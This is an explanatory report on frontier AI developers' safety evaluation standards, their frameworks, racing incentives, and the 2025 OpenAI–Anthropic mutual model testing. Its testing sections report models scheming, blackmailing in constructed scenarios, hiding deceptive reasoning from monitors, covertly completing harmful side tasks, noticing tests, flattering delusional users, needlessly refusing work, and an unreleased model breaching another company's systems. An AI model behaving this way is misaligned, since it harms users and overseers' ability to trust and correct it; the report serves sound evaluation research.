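# Shared safety evaluation standards among frontier AI developers, and influence over partners one does not control

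## What a common evaluation standard is, and what partial influence means

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the best known. Each tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyber attack or make a biological weapon, and each has published a safety framework, a policy that links levels of ability to safeguards. Each company wrote its own policy and can change it. A common evaluation standard would replace part of that discretion with agreed rules on what to test, how to test it, how to score and report the results, and which results call for action.

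Rivals that want such a rule face a difficulty familiar from other industries. An oil company may own a quarter of a well that another company drills. An airline may sell seats on a partner's aircraft, and an investor may put billions into an AI developer whose laboratories it does not run. Each bears some of the consequences of its partner's safety practices but has only partial influence over them, meaning that it has some power to affect what the partner does but cannot direct it.

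### One evaluation, from threat to response

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes safety evaluations in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* as measurements of one or more safety-relevant capabilities or behaviours of a model. There are several types. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most harm a model could help with before the developer adds guardrails. A safeguard evaluation repeats the test with the guardrails in place. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task using the model with a control group who attempt it using, say, only a web search. The difference between the two groups' results is the risk that the model adds.

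Cyberattacks are a good example of the whole sequence because OpenAI went through all of it publicly in 2025 and 2026. The threat is an intruder who uses a model to find flaws that a program's makers don't know about and to write code that exploits them. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The tester must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, meaning the prompts, repeated attempts and extra training that bring out a model's best performance. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November.

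Whether 76% is dangerous depends on a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, explains that a model is Critical for cyber attack if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. No exercise score translates directly into that definition. In early August the company had said only that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites both test results and expert assessments as the grounds. About three and a half weeks later, after more tests, the company found that Astra meets the threshold. It had to use judgement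 to decide whether the results met the threshold, and another company with the same results could have decided differently.

Part of the response came before the finding. In mid-August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) argued for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training, citing the early evidence on Astra and a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A model can do damage while its developer is still building and testing it, so a response that starts at release may come too late.

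### Five things developers could share

Developers could agree on a vocabulary, threat models, test procedures, thresholds, and a duty to act on results. Agreement on one of these gives little reason to expect agreement on the next.

Vocabulary is the easiest thing to share, because a company can adopt a definition without changing anything it does. The Forum published its taxonomy because current evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology". But two developers that both report a "maximal capability evaluation" may have used quite different threat models, which are specific accounts of who might cause harm with a model and how. The Forum's examples are a person who abuses ordinary paid access and a thief who has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but lacks the computing power to retrain it much. Anthropic's *Responsible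 Scaling Policy* (2026) draws a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons. One of its thresholds concerns people with an undergraduate science degree or similar background, and another concerns well-funded teams that would otherwise need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model may greatly help the first group even if it doesn't help the second.

Even if the developers agree on the attacker, they still have to choose the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts and the effort spent on elicitation, all of which affect scores. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy changelog that some of its tests before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason in steps. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Still, a rival that had used those techniques on an equally capable model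 would have reported a higher score, and its model would have looked more dangerous. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each used its own tests.

A single agreed number would not get around this. In late 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, with perplexity as the main yardstick, supplemented by other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. Reporting also has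 gaps. In September 2026 OpenAI pointed out, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, that the industry had no common framework for disclosing cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

Agreeing on a threshold is harder still, because companies must agree on how much risk is tolerable, and further measurement would not settle that question. Two companies could run the same exercise in the same harness, both get 76%, and disagree about whether the result is an early warning or a reason to stop.

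A shared threshold may also oblige nobody to do anything. The Altman and Brockman proposal would have companies prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level, but InfoCom notes that it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. An earlier OpenAI statement, which Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes, describes standards as shared definitions of good evidence and agreed baselines for safeguards. Those cover much of the procedure but not what happens if a company falls below the baseline, which a planned standards authority for the industry would have to settle.

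Developers can also accept a duty, and a judge, before they agree on tests. Anthropic now declines to fix in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it says the science moves too fast. It would have each developer make a strong argument that its models are safe, and would ideally let third parties judge whether the argument is good enough. Until third parties do so, each company judges its own argument. Anthropic's policy lists as a drawback that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

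### Three frameworks on cyber attack

The developers' safety rules in use in late 2026 differ in their terms for cyber attack, in what triggers a response and in what the response is. OpenAI applied its April 2025 version to Astra while already rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind's version dates from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026.

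OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses severe harm through "Tracked Categories", including cybersecurity. A model with High ability needs safeguards before deployment, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains, and one with Critical ability also needs them during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague. That threshold depends on whether a model can automate attacks, but a model might greatly help human attackers well before it can automate anything. The same commentary calls the Critical threshold extremely high, yet OpenAI rated Astra as Critical less than a year and a half after publishing the framework, sooner than such a high threshold might have suggested.

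Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's Critical threshold instead depends on what a model can do unaided. A model that made mediocre hackers far more destructive, but could not operate effectively without them, could cross Google's threshold and stay below OpenAI's Critical one.

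Google also sets an "alert threshold" below the main one, to catch a model that might cross the main threshold before its next full assessment. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan, which may include moving the alert threshold if the model is still far from the main one. If a model crosses the main threshold, its weights need protection at Google's security level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google recommends nothing stricter for cyber, reasoning that automated defences and society's adaptation would reduce the harm from a theft. Before external release, an internal body must also accept a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse risks such as cyber attack, Google requires these deployment safeguards only for external release. Internal use and further development can continue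 without them, whereas OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards at that stage. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stronger security standard but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. Anthropic may still have a procedure for cyber risk, since it deals with legal requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, in separate documents. It can also act without a threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company had held back the general release of new advanced models so that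 safety and security measures could keep pace. But outsiders cannot learn from the policy in advance which cyber result would stop an Anthropic model.

These frameworks can also let a developer weaken its safeguards because of what its rivals release. Google takes other public models into account, so if a competitor's model is equally capable and poorly guarded, releasing Google's adds little risk and weaker safeguards may be enough. This reasoning is sound for any one release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful developer's safeguards become the standard for the rest.

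Anthropic made a larger change of this kind in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original promise as one to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. The rewritten policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. "Highly capable" here means, roughly, that AI could replace Anthropic's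 entire research staff at competitive cost, or that automated research is doubling the pace of AI progress. A model that was dangerous only because it could aid cyber attacks would trigger neither commitment. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it has not promised to.

The company's reason is that if one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and careful developers will lose influence, though it says this has not yet happened. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, argues that the change is smaller than it looks, because the old policy reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. This is a fair point about the wording, but it also means that the earlier promise was weaker than many readers thought.

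### When careful testing holds, and when it needs a sanction

Anthropic's argument is about incentives, and a small example with invented payoffs shows when it is right. Developers A and B each have a model almost ready. Each can either test carefully and hold the release until its safeguards work, or rush. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B tests carefully | B rushes |
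|---|---|---|
| A tests carefully | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to be careful, A gets 4 from being careful and 3 from rushing, perhaps because an accident would spoil the market for both. If A expects B to rush, A gets 0 from being careful and 2 from rushing. The same holds for B. So there are two stable outcomes, both careful or both rushing, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's being careful. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from rushing, so A does better by being careful when *p* is above two thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A shared standard with credible reporting could be enough here, because it only has to raise *p*.

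Now let the reward for rushing alone rise from 3 to 5, because the first company to release captures most of the customers.

| | B tests carefully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests carefully | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Rushing now gives each developer a higher payoff whatever the other does (5 against 4 if the other is careful, 2 against 0 if the other rushes). Both therefore rush and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and better information does not solve it, because A does better by rushing even when A is certain that B will be careful.

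A sanction can make mutual care stable. Suppose a developer that rushes expects to lose *s*, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Rushing against a careful rival then earns 5 − *s*, so mutual care is stable once *s* is above 1. Mutual rushing also remains stable until *s* passes 2, after which care is the better choice whatever the other developer does. If an inspector catches half of all rushed releases, the penalty must exceed 2 to protect an existing agreement and 4 to create one between developers that distrust each other. If the inspector catches only one in ten, those thresholds must rise to 10 and 20.

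Repeated interaction can deter rushing without a fine. Suppose developers choose between care and rushing with every new model, and each responds to a single defection by rushing all later releases. Being careful is then in a developer's interest as long as it values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. This holds only if defections are visible and there is a next round. Retaliation does little to deter a developer that expects one release to put it permanently ahead.

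Anthropic's two conditional commitments make sense as a strategy for the first table. A developer with a clear lead loses little by being careful, and *p* is high when there is strong evidence that the others are careful. The policy contains no promise to delay in the ordinary case, when rivals are close and nobody can see well what they are doing. OpenAI has described being in that position. According to InfoCom, it says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

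People disagree about which table is closer to the truth. Developers have sometimes chosen care without a sanction. Anthropic put off training its next advanced models by six weeks in late 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that this was a significant delay given the competition. In the same essay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, he called voluntary commitments insufficient and asked for regulators with the power to stop training or deployment, which is what one would want if the second table were accurate. Both tables also include only the two developers. If most of the harm from a rushed release would fall on the public, an outcome that suits A and B may still be bad, and a standard written by A and B alone may be too lax.

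### Partners without control

Companies in other industries have developed legal forms to handle the same difficulty. A joint venture is a business that two or more companies own together while otherwise staying separate. One partner, called the operator, runs it day to day, while a non-operating partner owns a share but does not run it. A consortium is looser. Its members stay independent and pursue a common purpose under agreed rules, and they need not own anything together. AI developers with a common evaluation standard would look most like a consortium, while a large investor in one of them is closer to a non-operating partner.

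A partner without control has seven main means of influence.

- Votes let it take part in decisions, though a small share counts for little if the others can reach the pass mark, the share of votes a proposal needs, without it.
- A veto covers reserved matters, decisions that cannot go ahead without a named partner's consent, and lets that partner block a step but not order one.
- Information rights oblige the operator to hand over test results, plans and news of incidents.
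- An audit lets the partner, or someone it appoints, compare what the operator reports with the records and the work itself.
- Seconded staff are the partner's own people working inside the operator, where they can notice what never reaches a report; Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators with the same access as an employee applies the idea to AI laboratories.
- Money gives influence when the partner can attach safety conditions to it, or hold back the next payment.
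- The right to leave lets the partner withdraw its capital, its custom or its name, which worries the operator only if it needs them, and a partner that has left usually loses the other six.

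## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and on 27 August each company published its findings. Neither owned a share of the other or had a vote in its decisions, so each could see only what its rival agreed to show. OpenAI (2025) called the exchange the first major exercise of its kind between laboratories.

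Most of the tests measured propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a chance to cause harm, rather than capabilities, meaning the most harm it could help someone do. Propensities matter because a capable model is more dangerous if it also deceives its users. But the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks mostly concern capabilities, so hardly any result could have required either company to add safeguards.

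### Models, access and safeguards

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and ran the same tests on its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for comparison. Anthropic tested those four OpenAI models and used the same two Claude models for comparison. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. The Claude models have a setting that turns this reasoning on or off. OpenAI left it on in most of its tests, while Anthropic had it off in its main tests.

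OpenAI and Anthropic each tested only models that the other had already released, using the public API (application programming interface), which any software developer can use to send requests to a model. The only special access was that each company relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its models, because the filters would have interfered with the tests. iAfrica reported that the companies temporarily opened their proprietary models to each other, which suggests broader access than they gave.

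The results therefore apply to the models and not to the products people use. ChatGPT adds its own instructions and filters. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025), Anthropic's account of its half of the work, cautions that many of its findings will not carry over to ChatGPT.

The companies had similar API access, but OpenAI could see more of Anthropic's models than Anthropic could see of OpenAI's. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning and quoted passages in its report. Anthropic had to leave out every test that depends on a model's private reasoning text. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools best supported.

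OpenAI tested whether Claude follows the right instructions, resists attempts to get around its safeguards, invents facts, and schemes. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models help with misuse, flatter their users, act to preserve themselves, report wrongdoing to outsiders, and evade oversight. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of a serious misunderstanding.

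### OpenAI's tests of Claude

An instruction hierarchy ranks the instructions a model receives. The developer's built-in rules come first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. In one of OpenAI's tests, a simulated user tries to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini.

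The Claude models also did best in longer conversations where a user keeps pushing the model to break a rule set by the business deploying it. OpenAI's testers had found these conversations by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude. A good score shows that Claude does not share those weaknesses, but it is much weaker evidence about weaknesses specific to Claude, which nobody had looked for. The scoring was also crude in places. When a simulated user described a life-threatening emergency, every model ignored an instruction to reply only in poems and gave plain advice. The test counted this as a failure, though OpenAI rightly considered it the safe response.

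A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help that its developer has forbidden. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, or roughly 1,200 prompts. An automated grader scored each reply for harmfulness. OpenAI's main measure is one minus that score, averaged over the most harmful tenth of the attempts, so a model gets full marks only if even its worst replies are harmless. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were strongly resistant, as were both Claude models, which scored slightly lower. All four failed at least a few times, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed considerably more often.

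After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from the grader. It tended to fail replies that steered a request towards something lawful without bluntly refusing, which the Claude models gave more often. In one example, a landlord wanted help hiding discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright, then listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and passed. Opus 4 listed similar criteria and the landlord's duties under the Fair Housing Act, but the grader failed it because it never said no. The scores therefore made Claude look easier to misuse than it was.

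In a second jailbreak test, the model acted as a mathematics tutor who must not give away the answer. One prompt got past all but one of the models. o3 and o4-mini did very well, as did Sonnet 4 without reasoning, which scored far higher than Opus 4 with reasoning. OpenAI's models also have a separate channel for the deploying business's instructions. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI based its comparison on results without the channel. The comparison was therefore fair to Claude, but it left out a protection that OpenAI's customers can use.

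OpenAI tested for hallucination, the invention of false facts, by asking the models for details about real people and by asking short factual questions chosen to be hard for ChatGPT. The models could not search the web. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, and as a result made very few false claims about people. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. On the short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

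On music questions, Opus 4 declined to answer 62% of the time and was right in half of the answers it gave, which makes 19 right and 19 wrong out of 100 questions. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the time and was right in a quarter of its answers, or about 5 right and 14 wrong. Sonnet 4 would therefore rank higher under a standard that counts only errors, and Opus 4 under one that counts correct answers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who helped arrange the exercise, thought that OpenAI's models should probably refuse more and Anthropic's answer more.

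OpenAI's last group of tests concerned scheming, which here included lying, deliberately underperforming on a test, and meeting an objective in a way that defeats the user's purpose. OpenAI had designed 13 simulated tasks with Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator. In one task, a model can obtain a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it, then finds that using it would bring a much better result. OpenAI ran each task 100 times per model and averaged each model's scheming rate across the 13 tasks. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest averages. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off, and o4-mini did about as badly as Opus 4 with reasoning on. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports averages below 25% across the systems tested.

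Such an average doesn't show whether a model's scheming is concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them. A model that schemes in every run of one task and never in the other 12 averages 7.7%, nearly the same as a model that schemes in about 8% of runs on every task. A developer might be able to find and fix the first model's problem, but would need to monitor the second model everywhere. OpenAI therefore also counted how many tasks each model completed with no scheming, with a scheming rate below 5%, and with a rate below 50%.

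OpenAI's access to Claude's reasoning led to a safety-relevant finding about a rival's model that a score alone would not have revealed. Opus 4's reasoning tended to avoid any language of deception even when the model went on to deceive, whereas o3's reasoning usually made its plan to lie explicit, so a monitor could catch it. In some runs, both models also wrote that the situation was probably a test. This weakens the evidence from good behaviour, because the same model might behave differently when it saw no sign of a test.

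### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Opus 4 that plays the user and builds up elaborate situations over a long conversation, working from 250 starting ideas. Anthropic pooled about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with 250 of 80 turns, and had Opus 4 score them without seeing which model had taken part. Bowman and colleagues consider clear differences between models informative, but not the absolute scores, because those depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of starting ideas.

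The models differed most clearly in how much they cooperated with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, including ones about terrorist attacks, illegal drugs and spyware, when the deploying business's instructions encouraged it. A direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more and helped less fully, while Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious.

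A model could score well on misuse tests by refusing everything, so Anthropic also scored the same conversations for needless refusals. These were rare, occurring in about 4% of conversations for o3, which had the highest rate, and in less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In one case, o3 was acting as a security assistant and declined even to review a requirements document.

Anthropic also used a second automated auditor, which chose its own lines of attack and tried many short conversations across 50 investigations per model. OpenAI's models were again somewhat easier to misuse than Claude, but o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models, even though Anthropic had changed only its method.

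Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user, or excessive praise. Every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to a dangerous form, in which the model comes to endorse a user's apparent delusions. The models usually objected at first and suggested that the user seek help, but became encouraging after the simulated user ignored this for a few turns. o3 could be sycophantic too. In one conversation, the auditor played a cancer patient who suspected an oncologist of poisoning them. o3 accepted the story as it grew to include several murders and organised crime, and gave detailed advice on collecting evidence.

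Anthropic also placed models in hand-built scenarios where they could blackmail someone. o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenarios to make them work for these two models, so the figures are not comparable with those for other models. Bowman and colleagues suggest reading such results as proof that a model will sometimes do this, not as a measure of how misaligned it is.

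Anthropic's own models looked worse than OpenAI's on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated jobs. Each model has to carry out an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one, and the test checks whether a monitoring model notices. The Claude models succeeded significantly more often, which made them the greater risk in absolute terms. Most of the difference probably came from how well the models could use tools in Anthropic's set-up, and all the success rates were too low to alarm Anthropic. Including the test still suggests that the company wanted to do more than embarrass a competitor.

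### What limited the comparison

Each company knew its own models better, which could distort the results in either direction. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by looking for failures in its own models, which probably made the tests easier for Claude. Anthropic's harness made its tests harder for OpenAI's models, because Anthropic had built and optimised it for Claude and it passed tool requests as plain text instead of using OpenAI's built-in method. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations, most often by saying they would use a tool and then ending their turn without doing so. A model that cannot use its tools will also fail at a complicated deception, so a low deception score might reflect these errors more than honesty. Anthropic did not think the problem substantially changed its results on misuse or sycophancy.

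The scores may also be unreliable. Hiding a model's name from the judge removes one source of bias, but a Claude judge might still prefer replies written in Claude's style. OpenAI found that its own grader made more mistakes about Claude than about OpenAI's reasoning models, and it caught those mistakes only because people read the replies. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Government institutes have since run the same tests on the same model to see how much the set-up alone changes a score.

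The most trustworthy findings are those both companies reached with different tools. In both OpenAI's jailbreak tests and Anthropic's misuse tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than the reasoning models of the time. Because OpenAI's own results were similar, Anthropic's are hard to attribute to its harness or to a wish to make a competitor look bad. Such agreement is probably the best argument for having rivals test each other even before they share a standard.

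### What the companies learned and changed

OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models generally matched its existing research priorities. It had launched GPT-5 in early August, before the results came out, and reported that the new model was less sycophantic, hallucinated less and resisted misuse better. It attributed part of the improvement on misuse to a new training method. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1, which it tested after the exercise, improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy compared with Opus 4. It had also changed the standing instructions it gives its models, and expected the change to reduce sycophancy for many users.

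Neither company named a change it had made to a model because of the other's findings. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after the testing ended, which left little time for changes. The exercise may have influenced later training in unpublished ways, but on the public record it confirmed problems OpenAI already wanted to fix.

The companies gave the exercise more credit for improving the tests. OpenAI re-examined some of its internal evaluations and found Anthropic's tests of more unusual subjects, such as whistleblowing, useful. It also wanted more standardised test software to make future rounds easier. Anthropic said the work had helped it refine its tools.

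Zaremba and Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the report, wanted joint tests to cover more areas and future models, and hoped that other laboratories would join. But Carlini and his colleagues wrote in the report that they expected such close coordination to be a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and skill with unfamiliar models. They argued that publishing test materials for anyone to use may reach more developers with less effort. Anthropic was already doing this with SHADE-Arena and its blackmail scenarios.

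The 2025 results are out of date and are not a sound basis for choosing between the companies' current models. By December 2026 OpenAI was supplying its GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Anthropic followed Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 and then newer generations.

### The binding agreement discussed in 2026

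In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had considered a more formal arrangement. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would have tested the other's models for flaws and dangers. Each would have had API access to the models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

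Like the 2025 exercise, the draft covered only released models, but it would have added a legal obligation. In 2025 each company depended on the other's goodwill for access, and a contract would have made it harder to withdraw. The terms reported by 华尔街见闻 do not include a duty to publish findings, fix problems or delay a release.

Press reports conflict on what happened next. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* reported that the companies were negotiating, and Rai added that details might change as the talks went on. Two days after Rai's article, Ehsan (2026), citing a podcast's summary of the coverage, wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal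 for unknown reasons.

These accounts are second-hand or further removed, and the original report favours Ehsan's version. The Information's headline uses the past tense to describe the companies as nearing a deal, and its opening places a possible solution "in the recent past", which suggests but doesn't prove that the talks had stopped. The best-supported conclusion is that the companies discussed a draft in 2026 and that no signed agreement had been reported by early December. They remained in contact on other matters. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on steps to address safety.

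Ehsan gives reasons such a deal might fail, though nobody has confirmed that any of them stopped this one. Testing shows a competitor a model's abilities and weak points. The tester could also use the answers it collects for distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. Both worries seem weaker for this draft than for a deal that covered unreleased models. A company that sells API access has already exposed its model to every customer, and the promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent distillation. But neither company could easily check that the other had deleted everything.

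Ehsan's other reason is liability. A company that releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing leaves a record that it knew of the risk. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both laboratories, has said that such a company's liability would be "enormous". On this argument, a developer is better off staying out of mutual testing, and only a rule that binds every developer removes the temptation to do so. The 2025 exercise counts against a strong version of the claim, since both companies volunteered and published the findings. But the models they tested were already on sale, and a written warning just before a launch would be much harder to explain away in court.

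At a conference in September 2026, Musk proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies test one another's models before release and raise the alarm if they find cause for concern. He admitted that his rivals had not accepted, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Under his plan, the company that built a model would presumably still decide whether to release it.

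### Access as a means of influence

When two companies test each other's models, either can withdraw the other's access. In early August 2025, after the tests but before publication, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its tools. It objected that OpenAI's staff had used Claude in ways that Anthropic's terms of service forbade, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. Anthropic alone could decide whether to make that exception. The dispute did not stop the companies from publishing their results later that month.

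In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which now owns xAI, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. In December the companies reached a new agreement. The Standard reports that OpenAI kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and obtained stronger protections over how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The threat to withdraw access probably helped OpenAI protect its own technology, but nothing in the reported deal concerns how SpaceX tests or releases the models it builds.

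Companies that test each other might also go easy on each other for fear of a harsh report in return, or of losing access. There is little sign of this in the 2025 reports, since Anthropic published examples of GPT-4.1 helping with terrorism and OpenAI published examples of Opus 4 planning to mislead. But they tested each other once, with no binding plan to do it again, and companies that expected to do so every year would have more reason to be lenient.

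Mutual testing mainly produces findings, and some embarrassment when they are bad. A company that expects a competitor to test its model may take more care, and customers can react to what the competitor publishes. In the earlier game between two developers, good results give each more reason to believe that the other is careful. The gain is limited because tests of released models show only how careful the other company was last time. A bad result might also slightly penalize rushing, but it arrives after the release, when the company that rushed may already have won the customers.

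The tester had no say over releases in either the 2025 exercise or the reported draft. If Anthropic had found in June 2025 that GPT-4.1 was too dangerous to sell, it could have told OpenAI and then the public, but OpenAI could have kept selling the model. Neither company could examine models the other was about to release. OpenAI has since given more of this kind of access to outsiders who do not compete with it. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will see training data and some unreleased models.

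## Government institutes run the same tests on the same model

The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic could not separate differences between models from differences in set-up. Government institutes have studied the effect of set-up more directly by agreeing on models and tasks, then changing one setting at a time. They work through a network whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, with the UK as coordinator.

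In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found three published joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and none after that. The network has since focused on written guidance.

### One model, two sets of tests

In December 2024 the US and UK institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. They discussed methods and findings, but each ran its own tasks. Both used a simple harness, a program that sends the model a task and a record of its steps so far, runs the command the model returns, and repeats.

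To test cyber attack capability, the US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each task and could send up to 100 messages per attempt (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts (Pass@10), while the best comparison model solved 35%. Averaged over single attempts from the same runs, o1 solved 35% (Pass@1). It would therefore exceed a 40% threshold on Pass@10 but not on Pass@1, so anyone writing a standard with that threshold would have to specify the measure.

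The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On those it rated as suitable for a technical non-expert, o1's Pass@10 was 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model. Although o1 led the field in the American tests, the results are compatible because the tasks were different. But a developer that wanted to show its model was harmless could have cited this British score and ignored the American one.

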